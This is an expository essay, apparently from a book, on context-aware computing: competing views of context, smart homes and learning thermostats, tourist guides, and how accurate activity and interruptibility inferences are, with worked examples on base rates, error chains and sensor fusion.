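*Comparing two approaches to context* (Oulasvirta, Tamminen and Höök, 2005) calls the two camps realists and constructivists. Realists believe that contexts exist in the world and that computers with the right sensors and programs can recognise and adapt to them. Constructivists believe that people create contexts mentally and socially, and that computers should give people resources for managing them. The paper compares the approaches in three application domains and finds fundamental differences, but it argues that each camp gains from considering the other and that a middle ground exists.

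Each camp holds one belief about what context is and another about who should manage it, but a person can hold either belief without the other. Someone who sees a meeting as a human creation may still let a phone read the timetable. If the sound sensor is unreliable, someone who sees the meeting as a plain fact may still want the chair to press a button. Designers can therefore decide who should manage each context without agreeing on what context is.

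In Lueg's theatre, a transmitter at the door could reliably detect that a phone is in the building, and the theatre's calendar could probably distinguish a performance from a reception. A parent waiting for news from a hospital would decide whether to leave the ringer on. This division is sensible, but someone must still work out beforehand which decisions belong to whom, and Greenberg's point about specifying context in advance applies to that list too.

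### What Dourish's designs achieve

Conversation shows that people can specify a procedure in advance without specifying what will be relevant. Suchman describes the rules of turn-taking that Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson found in recorded talk. Whenever a speaker's turn could end, the speaker may choose who talks next, for instance by asking someone a question. If the speaker doesn't, anybody else may start. If nobody does, the speaker may go on. These rules hold across all sorts of conversations, but they leave the topic and the order of speakers to the people talking. Software designers could likewise give people a procedure for deciding what is relevant without fixing the result in advance.

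Dourish's three design examples go in this direction. In the first, software shows users how secure their network connections are. People use laptops at the office, at home and on the road, and most programs hide the changes of network. Dourish and a colleague wanted to make these changes visible so that users could answer the question "is this system secure enough for the task I need to perform now?", since only users know what the task is. Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, had asked for similar openness from context-aware systems in general.

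His second example, Emigré, is software infrastructure for applications that move from device to device. The applications can reconfigure themselves to suit the available bandwidth or the way people are working, and users can inspect and change some of the structures that control how they do so. The third example is a shared workspace where people lay out documents and the software looks for piles, columns and clusters. Nobody has to define the categories first, and colleagues can negotiate them by moving the documents.

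These are sound ideas, but the first two avoid the difficulty Dourish raised. In both, the software mostly represents its own context: the network, the bandwidth and the arrangement of its components. Dourish admits that this kind of context is "more fixed", and it fits the representational view rather well. The software encodes the technical facts and leaves a human to judge the human situation. That is often the right division of labour, but it doesn't help with a phone that has to decide, before its owner has looked at it, whether to ring.

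The workspace comes closer, because its users create the structure while they work, but a programmer still decided beforehand what a pile looks like. Chalmers asks, "clusters and tables of what?", since a group of documents that looks neat on the screen may mean nothing for the work. He also notes that all three designs require people to pay attention to the system, whereas Weiser wanted computers that people stop noticing. Chalmers doesn't hold this against them, because even a carpenter who normally ignores the hammer has to look at it when its head comes loose, to fix it and be able to ignore it again.

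Dourish gives no results from users for any of the three programs. He calls them illustrations and says his aim was conceptual. They show that designers can build something useful on the weak claim, by leaving categories open and making the system's state visible. They are not evidence for the strong claim, because all three depend on representations that somebody designed.

### Past use as present context

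Chalmers thought the interactional view was incomplete too. He took up the sociologist Anthony Giddens's objection that ethnomethodologists focus so closely on the people in a scene that they underestimate the influence of those who are absent. People interpret a situation using what they and others have done before, so Chalmers considered the past part of the present context, and context-aware systems had made little use of it. Museum guide systems, for example, might record which exhibits a visitor had seen, but not how other people had used those exhibits or what they did next.

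His group at the University of Glasgow built a system called George Square for pairs of tourists exploring the city. Each visitor carried a tablet that logged the places they went, the photographs they took and the web pages they opened. The software searched the logs of past visits for periods that shared places and pages with the visitor's recent activity, and recommended other places, photographs and pages from those periods. Each visitor also saw their companion's recommendations, so the two could compare them and decide what to do.

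This approach specifies less in advance than a fixed rule does, because no designer has to state which places belong together or what makes two visits alike. Those patterns come from use and change as more people add to the record. But Chalmers's group still decided beforehand to log locations, photographs and web pages. Tourists who spent an hour in a gallery to get out of the rain would leave much the same record as tourists who came for the paintings, and the next visitor would get the same recommendations from either. User trials were still under way when Chalmers wrote, so he could not yet say whether the recommendations were any good.

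## Why did systems act wrongly even when their sensors were right?

When a tourist waited out the rain in a gallery, George Square logged the visit accurately, but the log was a poor basis for recommendations. Many context-aware systems similarly registered a situation correctly and then responded wrongly. Engineers call such systems brittle, meaning that they work in the cases their designers planned for but fail in slightly different ones.

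In 2002, the interaction designer Thomas Erickson gave the example of a man who pulls over in a rental car, leaves the engine running and gets out to buy a newspaper. The car locks its doors behind him. Its sensors had correctly detected that the engine was running and that a door had just closed. The car's designer presumably took these two facts to mean that a driver had got in and was about to set off, which is usually true.

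Erickson had heard that newer rental cars wait to lock their doors until someone presses the accelerator or there is a weight in the driver's seat. That rule would have kept Tom from being locked out, but a dog or a toddler who climbs into the driver's seat can still lock him out. The designer could add a minimum weight, which would exclude the toddler but not a large dog. Erickson objected that such additions never amount to awareness, because they only connect a handful of readings to an action. Each addition also makes the system harder to understand, so people lose some control over it.

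A missing seat sensor can explain the first car's mistake, but missing sensors don't explain Erickson's other examples as well. In one, a conference speakerphone picks up a man's muttered insult about the chief executive and amplifies it for everyone listening remotely. The microphones worked perfectly, but to avoid amplifying the insult, the phone would have had to distinguish remarks meant for the meeting from those that weren't.

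Erickson's explanation depends on computers lacking common sense. Working out what an ordinary situation calls for takes a great deal of everyday knowledge, and nobody had found a good way to build it into machines. He thought anyone over eight could explain why the phone should not have broadcast the insult. Designers piled up rules because they had no true artificial intelligence, and he concluded that they should leave the judgement to people. If machines acquire common sense, that conclusion needs a new defence. But common sense alone would not have let Tom's car detect that he had got out.

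### From a reading to an action

*At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (Edwards and Grinter, 2001) distinguishes four kinds of inference that a smart home might make, each of which can build on the one before.

| Inference | Example |
|---|---|
| From a sensor to a state | A badge is in the room, so its owner is too |
| From several facts to a state | Several people are in a meeting room, so they are having a meeting |
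| From a state to an intention | Someone in a meeting might want to share their notes |
| From an intention to an action | The system makes the notes available to the others |

The badge may be lying on a desk while its owner is elsewhere. Edwards and Grinter expected better sensors to overcome most errors of this kind, and thought such errors would do little harm as long as the system did little with the reading. They worried more about guesses based on other guesses, especially guesses about what somebody wants. Even if the badge reading is correct and the meeting is real, the system may be wrong to assume that someone wants to share their notes. The notes may contain a blunt remark about a colleague across the table, who can now read it.

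They recommended building functions that need little inference and giving up on those that need perfect knowledge of what people intend. A system between these extremes will sometimes be wrong, so its users have to be able to predict what it will do. To do that, they need to know how it responds to a given condition and how it detects that condition. They also need a way to override it. Tom probably knew neither the rule nor the sensors behind it, and he had no way to override the system from the pavement.

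### Rules, logic and shared vocabularies

Many designers encoded situations as rules, like those in the Watchdog file that played a rooster's crow for coffee. A rule is easy to write and check on its own, but rules affect one another. If one rule holds Roy Want's calls during meetings and another puts through every call from home, somebody has to decide which takes priority when his wife calls from home during a meeting. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 20 rules give 190 pairs to check.

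Others used logic, in which a program derives conclusions from general statements. One statement might be that anyone in a room with a meeting booked is in the meeting, and another that people in meetings do not want calls. If Want is in such a room, the program concludes that the phone should stay silent. These two statements cover every member of staff and every room, but the second is not always true, so the designer has to add exceptions for when the caller's child is ill, the meeting hasn't started, or everyone in the room is waiting for the call. Artificial intelligence researchers call the difficulty of completing such a list the qualification problem.

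In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. It might define a meeting as an event with participants, a place and a starting time, so that a calendar and a phone from different makers use the word the same way. This prevents many misunderstandings between programs, but designers must agree on the meanings beforehand, and Edwards and Grinter doubted that they could do so for every type of device. A handheld computer could print only because its programmers had already programmed it with what a printer is and how to communicate with one.

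Several projects of the time therefore standardised only how devices exchange messages and left people to supply the meaning. In Speakeasy, a system from PARC, the user decided whether and when to use each device. A shared vocabulary wouldn't determine what a device should do anyway. Two devices can use the same definition of a guest even if neither has any information about how warm this guest likes the room.

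People can now describe what they want in ordinary language. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a shift in smart-building research from hand-written rules towards rules that people build with the help of language models. The request still has to become conditions and commands that the devices accept, and this step can fail on its own. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on smart-home tasks, a user asked an agent to start a water heater. The agent found the right heater and looked up the command, which required a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but it supplied only the mode. The benchmark presents this as a representative case of one of its main error types.

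### Homes that learn their own rules

In *The Neural Network House* (1998), Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, argued that home automation had never become very popular because someone has to program the home. People who wouldn't program a video recorder were unlikely to program their heating, lights and appliances. He proposed a home that adapts to its inhabitants instead, so that no one would have to write rules.

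*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports that Mozer tried this for several months in his own house, the Adaptive House. He concluded that such a home has to teach its occupants how it works, so that they can respond sensibly when part or all of it fails. This was only one household, and an unusual one, because Mozer had built the system himself. But a typical buyer would understand the system less well and would presumably need the teaching more.

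In 2011 the Nest thermostat brought the idea to ordinary homes. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning, and it cost $249 when a standard programmable one cost $30 to $40. It built a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments in about a week, then kept revising it. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought one. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it.

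A Nest thermostat could record an adjustment correctly and still misjudge how long it should apply. One owner said in February 2012 that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of taking it out. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then treated this as something they would want every day. People turn the dial the same way whether they want a change every day at that time, only during a guest's stay, or just for that night. The owner said "we don't live by the clock", but the schedule could hold only times and temperatures.

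Other owners changed how they used the thermostat to get a better schedule. One had adjusted the temperature constantly during the first week because it was fun, and the Nest learned a schedule that was "all over the map". He deleted it and from then on made no more than about three changes a day. Another wrote his schedule by hand so that the Nest would not learn from his family, whose settings he considered wasteful.

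Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought its learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a constant temperature, so their past adjustments predicted later ones well. Most participants were satisfied overall, mainly because the Nest was much easier to use than their old thermostat and they could control it from a phone. Even those who disliked the learning generally kept it on and corrected the schedule.

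Many interviewees were unsure whether the Nest saved them any energy, and the clearest saving in the interviews came from a change an owner made himself, not from the software. He saw in the Nest's energy history that his air conditioner was running for ten hours or more a day, so he raised the setting by one degree, and the running time dropped to six or seven hours. Yet *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports that evaluations of smart thermostats have consistently found energy savings. Both findings can be true, because a thermostat can save energy across thousands of homes and still cool one family's house for a guest who has left.

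The interviews are better evidence of how the learning went wrong than of how often it did. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of a Nest, 18 were men, and most participants were well off and keen on technology. They may have tolerated the Nest's mistakes longer than other buyers would.

Yang and Newman acknowledge that a better thermostat could also account for guests, humidity and the temperature outside. They still expect it to miss some things, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest "exception flagging", in which the thermostat learns from every adjustment except those the owner marks for it to ignore. This would be simple to program, but people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, since a guest who comes for the weekend may end up staying much longer.

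### Several people, one setting

A thermostat also has to set one temperature for everyone in the room. If one person wants 19 degrees and another wants 23, even a perfect record of both preferences doesn't determine the right temperature, and 21 may annoy them both.

*You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 Taiwanese families deal with such conflicts over energy. The researchers visited each family for about three hours, interviewed 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 separately, and had parents and children design technology for a real disagreement of theirs. Fathers more often set the devices up, mothers more often adjusted them as conditions changed, and children bargained or resisted. A schedule in such a home is likely to reflect the wishes of whoever set it up, while other people adapt it.

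The families also kept changing their minds about what counted as waste, usually for good reasons. In one example from Hong and colleagues, switching off the air conditioner at 2 a.m. saves energy on most nights but is wrong when a child is still awake. A lamp left on all night seems wasteful unless it is there for a child who fears the dark. Hong and colleagues conclude that a smart home should keep disagreements visible and let people revise its arrangements, rather than settle on one set of preferences. Because the evidence comes from interviews with families, and some of their "smart" appliances could not connect to anything, it is better evidence about how households make decisions than about how well automation performs.

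A much larger body of research supports this. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies related to home heating and found a recurring tension between tailoring heating to an individual and negotiating it among the people in a household. They also warn that people may find it hard to correct a system's control of the heating when the preferences it has inferred don't fit their household's situation.

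A change of devices is easier to handle. In the user studies of *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026), systems preserved people's preferences better through such a change when they stored the preferences as properties of the environment. For example, a preference for a dim living room in the evening still applies after a lamp is replaced, whereas a brightness setting for that particular lamp may not. The stored preference will still be wrong on an evening when someone needs more light, such as to find a dropped earring.

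### Combinations nobody designed

Researchers usually planned their experimental homes as a whole, but most people buy devices one at a time. Edwards and Grinter call the result an "accidentally" smart home. In their imagined example, a couple come downstairs at the weekend, turn on a radio programme about car repair and hear nothing. Their neighbours have bought wireless speakers that connect to the nearest source of sound. That is the couple's stereo, so the neighbours wake up to the programme instead.

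The stereo and the speakers were both working. The speakers followed a reasonable rule, but the nearest stereo belonged to someone else. With wired speakers, the couple could have followed the cable to see what they were connected to, but these speakers had no cable. Edwards and Grinter accepted that a security key could prevent this particular accident, but pointed out that passers-by were already connecting to the wireless networks of law firms and other offices from cars and park benches, despite the industry's emphasis on security.

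They also asked how residents would "debug" a home whose parts came from different makers at different times. Debugging a home is still tedious. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes how people who run open-source home automation click through screens to see which device changed state, then read error logs to find where the failure occurred.

### A tourist guide that guessed less

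Visitors responded much better to GUIDE, an electronic guide to the English city of Lancaster. It ran on an 850-gram tablet that got its position from wireless base stations around the city. Cheverst, Davies and colleagues tested it with 60 volunteers over about four weeks (*Developing a Context-aware Electronic Tourist Guide*). Visitors used it however and for as long as they liked. A researcher followed them and interviewed them afterwards.

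All 60 visitors found GUIDE's location-based directions and information useful and reassuring, and 59 enjoyed exploring the city with it. Fifty-three liked being able to use it as a tour guide, a map or a guidebook, while the other seven thought it offered too many choices. The visitors were volunteers accompanied by a researcher, and the team did not compare GUIDE with a paper guidebook. Still, the results show that ordinary visitors, many with no experience of the web, could use a context-aware system and like it.

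An earlier version showed only the links that the designers expected visitors to want at each spot. It had the right location, but people became frustrated when they could not ask about something they could see in the distance, so the team added ways to look up information that did not depend on the visitor's position. Another early version left closed attractions off the list of nearby places. Its opening times were correct, but some visitors only wanted to look at the architecture. The designers concluded that using context to remove items from a list was risky, and that using it to reorder them was safer.

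A more precise position would not have solved either problem. *Using and Determining Location in a Context-Sensitive Tour Guide* (Davies, Cheverst and colleagues, 2001) explains that the GUIDE team first chose satellite positioning (GPS) but found it little better than the base stations, which usually placed a visitor within 50 to 100 metres. Visitors mostly wanted to know about things they could see, and even an exact position doesn't reveal what someone is looking at. GUIDE therefore asked visitors whether the object was near or far away and showed them about a dozen pictures to choose from.

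GUIDE took more initiative when it planned tours. It scored each attraction and each route between attractions, adjusting the scores for factors such as the weather, the time of day and the visitor's interests. It added up the scores for every possible order of the chosen attractions and recommended the best. The tablet could handle at most nine attractions in a reasonable time, which already meant 9! = 362,880 possible orders. Davies and colleagues admitted that it was difficult even to judge whether a tour was good.

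Visitors could overrule GUIDE's recommendation, for instance to find the nearest café. Cheverst and colleagues allowed this so that the system would not seem too authoritarian, but it made the screens more complicated, and visitors found this part the hardest to use.

### Why some narrow uses lasted

In *Why is Context-Aware Computing Less Successful?*, Dargie (2011) compared failed projects with products that people adopted. Researchers spent years on phones that would sense their owner's situation and accept, reject or redirect calls accordingly. A simple list of missed calls turned out to be good enough. It works without detecting whether the owner is in a meeting, because the owner sees who called and decides whether to call back.

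Dargie concludes from such cases that a context-aware system should respond when someone asks it to, have a task with a clear beginning and end, and distinguish only a small number of situations. With few situations, designers can work through the possible side effects and ordinary users can configure the system. Dargie also points to compilers, which succeed in a "closed world" where the designer can assume that the software has all the relevant information or can work out a best answer from what it has. The argument rests on selected examples rather than a systematic comparison.

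Car navigation suits a closed-world model well. Affordable GPS receivers, which Abowd's *What next, Ubicomp?* dates to the mid-1990s, supplied the position, but the driver supplies the intention by typing in a destination. The trip has an obvious end, and the map lists the available roads. If the driver doesn't take a turning, the device can work out a new route without finding out whether she missed it or wanted petrol. It fails when the model leaves out something relevant, such as a road dug up since the last map update.

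Automatic screen rotation, which Schmidt and colleagues had built with two mercury switches, fits less well because, although it has few states, nobody asks for it each time. It also makes the same kind of mistake as Tom's car. When someone lies on their side in bed with a phone, the sensor correctly registers which way is down, but the picture rotates out of line with the reader's eyes. The reader notices at once, though, and can lock the rotation.

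The car locked Tom out even though its door lock had only two states and a clear moment to act, so a narrow task does not guarantee success. Locking him out was worse than locking him in, because from inside he could have pulled the handle and gone to buy his newspaper.

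## How often were the inferences wrong?

A single example like Tom's locked car shows how an inference can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need recordings of people doing something, a reliable record of what they were doing, and a test on recordings the program wasn't trained on. Physical movement suits such tests because people can wear an accelerometer, a cheap sensor that measures acceleration, while they walk, cycle or brush their teeth.

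### Recognising movement

Engineers train a program to recognise activities by giving it labelled examples. They cut the sensor signal into windows of a few seconds, calculate features for each window, such as the average acceleration and how much it varies, and supply the correct label. The program then labels new windows, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

In 2004, Ling Bao and Stephen Intille had 20 people wear five accelerometers on different parts of the body while they walked, read, ate, watched television and so on, with no researcher present. The best program identified the activity 84% of the time for people whose recordings it had not trained on. *Activity Recognition from Accelerometer Data* (Ravi, Dandekar and colleagues, 2005) described the experiment as the most successful and exhaustive up to then.

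Ravi and colleagues used a single accelerometer, worn near the pelvis, and recorded two people doing eight activities. Their study is tiny, but they ran the same programs on increasingly unfamiliar data. These are the results of their most consistent method, which combines the outputs of five programs:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both people, several days, mixed together | Other windows from the same mixture | 99.8% |
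| One person on one day | The same person on another day | 90.6% |
| One person on one day | The other person on another day | 65.3% |

The 99.8% is even less impressive than it looks because the test data overlapped with the training data. Each window lasted about five seconds and shared half its readings with the next one. Ravi and colleagues divided the windows at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. The chance that both of a test window's neighbours were also in the tenth part was about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the program had already trained on at least half of the readings in the test window.

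The error rate on another day varied by activity. In one representative test, the program labelled all 33 windows of tooth-brushing as standing or vacuuming, and all 19 windows of walking downstairs as walking upstairs. The tooth-brushing errors are unsurprising, because a sensor on the hip hardly registers the movement of brushing.

The 65.3% came from only two people, who may have been unusual. In *Real-Time Recognition of Physical Activities and Their Intensities Using Wireless Accelerometers*, Munguia Tapia, Intille and colleagues had 21 people aged 18 to 65 do up to 30 gym activities while wearing five accelerometers. The program was right 94.6% of the time when trained on data from the same person, and 56.3% when trained on data from the other participants.

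The 56.3% accuracy is far better than random guessing among 30 activities, which would be right about 3% of the time. Many of the mistakes were small, such as confusing walking on a level treadmill with walking at the same speed up a slight slope. When Munguia Tapia and colleagues merged the different intensities of each activity, accuracy on new people rose to 80.6%, close to Bao and Intille's figure. Accuracy on the same recordings therefore depends on how finely the activities are divided.

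They had hoped that a heart-rate monitor would help distinguish how intense an activity was. It raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points for people the system had not been trained on, because the same heart rate can mean a gentle walk for one person and a hard climb for another. The heart also takes time to speed up and slow down, so many errors occurred at the beginnings and ends of activities.

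These figures are about twenty years old and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of a modern watch. They are still a good reason to check whether any reported accuracy came from testing on people who were also in the training data.

### The same movement on another phone

A program can also fail to recognize a familiar activity because the device is new to it. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), by Stisen and colleagues, tested 36 phones, watches and tablets of 13 models from four manufacturers. Recognition often worked much worse across many devices than published results had suggested. How much worse depended on the device and the recognition method.

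*Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (Blunck, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2015) describes one test in which the researchers laid the devices still in six orientations and recorded their accelerometer readings. A motionless phone should register only gravity, so if two phones on the same table give different readings, the difference comes from the devices. For the activity tests, nine people carried eight phones and four watches while they cycled, sat, stood, walked and used the stairs.

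Sensors cause only some of the errors. *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018) points out that a phone's sampling rate, the number of readings it takes per second, can change when its processor is busy. Suppose someone takes two steps a second and the program expects 50 readings a second, or 25 per step. If a busy phone takes only 40 readings a second, there are 20 per step. A program that still assumes 50 readings a second will calculate two and a half steps a second, so the walk starts to look like a jog.

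Stisen and colleagues proposed grouping similar devices to reduce errors. This helps with differences between phones, but not with differences in how their owners walk.

### Can a sensor tell whether someone is busy?

Movement is easier to observe than whether a person would mind a call, which is the information Roy Want's switchboard required. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) put cameras and microphones in the offices of four university administrators and recorded 602 hours. About twice an hour, a loudspeaker asked them to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". The administrators were present for 672 of these prompts.

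The researchers then paid 40 people who did not know the administrators to watch the last 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt and guess the rating. On the five-point scale, the observers were right 30.7% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right 29.4% of the time. About half of their guesses rated the administrator as more interruptible than he or she had reported, and only 19% rated the administrator as less interruptible. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people may tend to see others as available when they want to interrupt them. Observers who were more confident were no more accurate.

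The observers did better when they only had to judge whether the administrator was highly non-interruptible, and were right 76.9% of the time. To find out whether a computer could match this, coders watched the recordings and noted 24 events or situations that a sensor might detect, such as a guest in the room or a hand on the mouse. The researchers trained programs on these notes without first having to build the sensors.

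| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not highly non-interruptible" | 68.0% |
| One hand-coded "sensor": is anybody talking? | 75.9% |
| Human observers | 76.9% |
| A real microphone, with hand-coded phone, keyboard and mouse use | 76.9% |
| Five hand-coded "sensors" that would be easy to build | 79.2% |
| Ten features chosen from the full hand-coded set | 82.4% |

The best program beat the observers, a strong result for such simple inputs, and knowing whether anyone was talking was almost enough by itself. Still, its 82.4% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never predicted "highly non-interruptible" would be wrong on 32 prompts in 100, compared with about 18 for the best program.

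The comparison with humans also favoured the program. It had trained on these four administrators' answers, while the observers were strangers who had practised on six clips. Each test used a random tenth of the pooled answers, so the program was always tested on people whose other answers it had trained on. The researchers also picked its ten features from almost 500 because they raised the accuracy on this data, which may have inflated its score. When they chose features by a method less tailored to the program, it did only about as well as the observers.

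In a later study of ten office workers, Fogarty, Hudson and Lai built real sensors and found them accurate enough to drive such models. This makes the result more credible for people with desks and telephones, but an open-plan office is noisier, and detecting a voice there doesn't show who is talking.

### The next year's students

Some systems try to infer states that last for weeks, such as depression, from how a person sleeps, moves and uses a phone. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Morris, Riskin and Mankoff, 2022) released over 700 person-years of phone and fitness-tracker data from 497 people, so that researchers could train a program on one group and test it on another. GLOBEM stands for Generalization of Longitudinal Behavior Modeling. Most earlier studies had used a single population over a short period.

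They tried 18 algorithms for detecting depression, including some designed to carry over to new groups. The algorithms showed potential, but none generalised well enough across the datasets. In a companion study, *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed two algorithms for this problem. The better one slightly outperformed the existing methods in most tests. They suspect that differences between individuals are the main obstacle.

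The data came from students at the University of Washington between 2018 and 2021, a period that includes the start of the pandemic. A program trained on the first two years might have learned that it was unusual for a student to stay home almost all the time, which nearly everyone did in spring 2020.

Researchers still use these cohorts to test whether a method holds up from one year to another. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) uses them to evaluate early detection of depression. Its records of who was depressed come from short weekly questionnaires and a longer one at the end of term.

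### Where the right answers come from

Every accuracy figure measures how often a program's output matches labels that the researchers treat as correct, called the ground truth. Good labels for movement are fairly easy to get. Ravi and colleagues timed each activity with a stopwatch and discarded ten seconds at either end, when the wearer was probably standing still to press the button. This works for a short activity such as sit-ups, but few people would tolerate it all day. In *Acquiring In Situ Training Data for Context-Aware Ubiquitous Computing Applications*, Intille, Bao and colleagues wrote that researchers need large collections of labelled examples, which are difficult to collect where people live and work.

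Researchers usually have to ask people about their moods and availability, but people are least likely to answer when the answer matters most. In the office study, the administrators clearly heard 54 of the prompts but didn't reply within 30 seconds. Fogarty and colleagues found that nearly all of these cases involved a phone call or a guest, and labelled all 54 "highly non-interruptible".

This decision was sensible, but it accounts for 54 of the 215 cases with that label, a quarter of them. It also makes the label easier for the programs to predict, because the best predictors were talking and using the telephone. The programs therefore partly learned the researchers' assumption that a person who is talking and ignores a prompt doesn't want interruptions.

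People also use scales differently. One administrator gave the most welcoming rating to 32% of the prompts and another to 7%. They may have had different jobs, temperaments or ideas of what a 1 meant, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the ratings alone. A depression questionnaire has the same weakness, and it also depends on what students remember and are willing to report.

One year's dataset in the study by Xu and colleagues had no depression questionnaires, so they used a small model to estimate who was depressed from a different questionnaire about emotions. On a year with both questionnaires, the model was right 74.5% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the year without depression questionnaires, a perfect depression detector would have disagreed with the labels for about one student in four, and those disagreements would have been counted as errors.

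### A phone in another room

An inference can be wrong even when the sensor reading is accurate and the program works correctly, because the measured quantity only stands in for the fact of interest. For example, a phone can report its own position to within a few metres while its owner is in another building. This is called proxy error, and a better receiver doesn't reduce it.

In *Farther Than You May Think* (2006), Patel and colleagues followed 16 phone owners for several weeks and found that the phone was within arm's reach only 58% of the time, though many developers had assumed that people always carried their phones. Dey, Wac and colleagues repeated the study with 28 smartphone owners over four weeks in *Getting Closer* (2011), perhaps expecting people to keep these more useful devices closer. The phone was still within arm's reach about half the time, but it was in the same room as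 its owner almost 90% of the time.

How well a phone stands in for its owner depends on what is being inferred. Its position is an excellent guide to which city the owner is in and a decent guide to which room, but it predicts whether the owner will feel the phone vibrate at close to chance. An activity program that is 95% accurate on a phone in a pocket will correctly report that a phone on the kitchen table is still, but a step counter that relies on it will record the owner as inactive even if they spent the afternoon mowing the lawn.

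The error from using a phone as a proxy for its owner is at least partly predictable. Patel and colleagues could predict whether a phone was near its owner with 86% accuracy from simple facts such as the time, the nearest mobile mast and whether the phone was charging. A phone charging at two in the morning, for example, is probably a poor guide to whether its owner is moving.

### Rare situations and false alarms

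Dargie noted that by 2011 researchers had reported remarkable accuracy in recognising context, but real applications were still missing. He thought even "being in a meeting" had proved harder to detect than expected, partly because it was unclear when and how often a system should check.

Take a detector for a situation that holds 2% of the time, such as a driver being too drowsy to drive safely. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 95% of the moments when the situation holds. Its specificity is also 95%, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of the moments when the situation doesn't hold. In 10,000 moments:

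| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation holds** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Situation doesn't hold** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28%. The general formula is:

P(situation | alarm) = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is how often the situation holds. Here the formula gives 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), again 28%. The detector's overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 98% that a device would score if it never raised an alarm.

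The false alarms come from the 98% of moments when nothing is happening, so improving sensitivity barely helps. Even if the detector caught every real case, only 29% of its alarms would be correct. Raising specificity to 99% would increase that to 66%, and reaching 90% would require a specificity of about 99.8%.

The base rate also explains why a detector can do well in one study and badly in daily life. The administrators were highly non-interruptible in 32% of their prompts. At that rate, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

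Dargie asked how often to check, and checking more often produces more false alarms. If the detector checks once a minute through a 16-hour day, it makes 960 checks and produces about 47 false alarms. These would probably come in clusters, because whatever causes a false alarm at 10.15 is often still there at 10.16.

### Errors that add up along a chain

Most context-aware systems make several inferences in a row, and an error rate for one of them leaves out the rest. To hold a call for Roy Want, a system might infer from a signal that his badge is in the meeting room, from the badge that he is there, from the other badges that a meeting is under way, and from the meeting that he doesn't want to talk. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

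0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The whole chain holds in about 81% of calls. When it fails, the caller may still get the right treatment by luck, for instance if Want left his badge in the meeting room and is asleep in his office.

Errors are rarely independent, but assuming that they are gives a result close to the worst case, with the whole chain correct about 81% of the time. If the mistakes never coincided, the four 5% error rates would add up to 20%, and the chain would be correct 80% of the time. If they always coincided, it would be correct 95% of the time.

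A single weak step lowers overall reliability far more. If three steps are each 95% reliable and the fourth is only 56.3% reliable, like the gym program on a new person, all four will be right only 48% of the time. Making the other three perfect would raise this only to 56.3%.

### Labels for readings

A program can't allow for these errors if each reading arrives as a bare fact. Researchers use the term "quality of context" for metadata, or information about information, that records how far a program should trust a reading. Four details are especially useful. For Want's location, two sources might supply these:

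| | Badge system | Diary |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Infrared sensor in the meeting room | Want's own entry |
| **Age** | 20 seconds | Six days |
| **Precision** | One room | "Dentist", no address |
| **Confidence** | 77% | None given |

The receptionist's screen already showed some of this, but the Context Toolkit reported a sensor's resolution and accuracy only when a program requested them.

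A confidence figure is useful only if it means the same thing across sources. The badge system's 77% reflected how much the badge had moved around, but didn't account for the possibility that someone else was wearing it. To test that figure, an engineer would have to collect many readings of 77% and check how often the person was actually there. If the person was there about 77% of the time, the source is well calibrated. This check requires ground truth, which is hard to get.

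### When the sources disagree

Want's badge places him in the meeting room while his diary places him at the dentist. Sensor fusion combines such sources into one estimate, and engineers had wanted it from early on. Gellersen, Schmidt and Beigl, in *Multi-Sensor Context-Awareness in Mobile Devices and Smart Artefacts*, proposed replacing one powerful sensor, such as a camera, with several cheap and simple ones. To detect that someone is asleep, a device could combine darkness, silence, the time of night, a horizontal body and a particular pattern of movement. It would need the last two readings because an empty bedroom is also dark and silent at night.

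Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh conflicting sources. It multiplies the odds before any evidence by a likelihood ratio for each source. This ratio is how often the source gives a given reading when the claim is true, divided by how often it does so when the claim is false. The figures below are invented, but a laboratory could measure its own.

1. At this hour, Want is in the meeting room on one day in five. The odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.
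2. The badge system shows him there 90% of the time when he is there and 5% of the time when he isn't. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18.
3. His diary has him somewhere else on 10% of the occasions when he is in the room and 60% of those when he isn't. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or one sixth.
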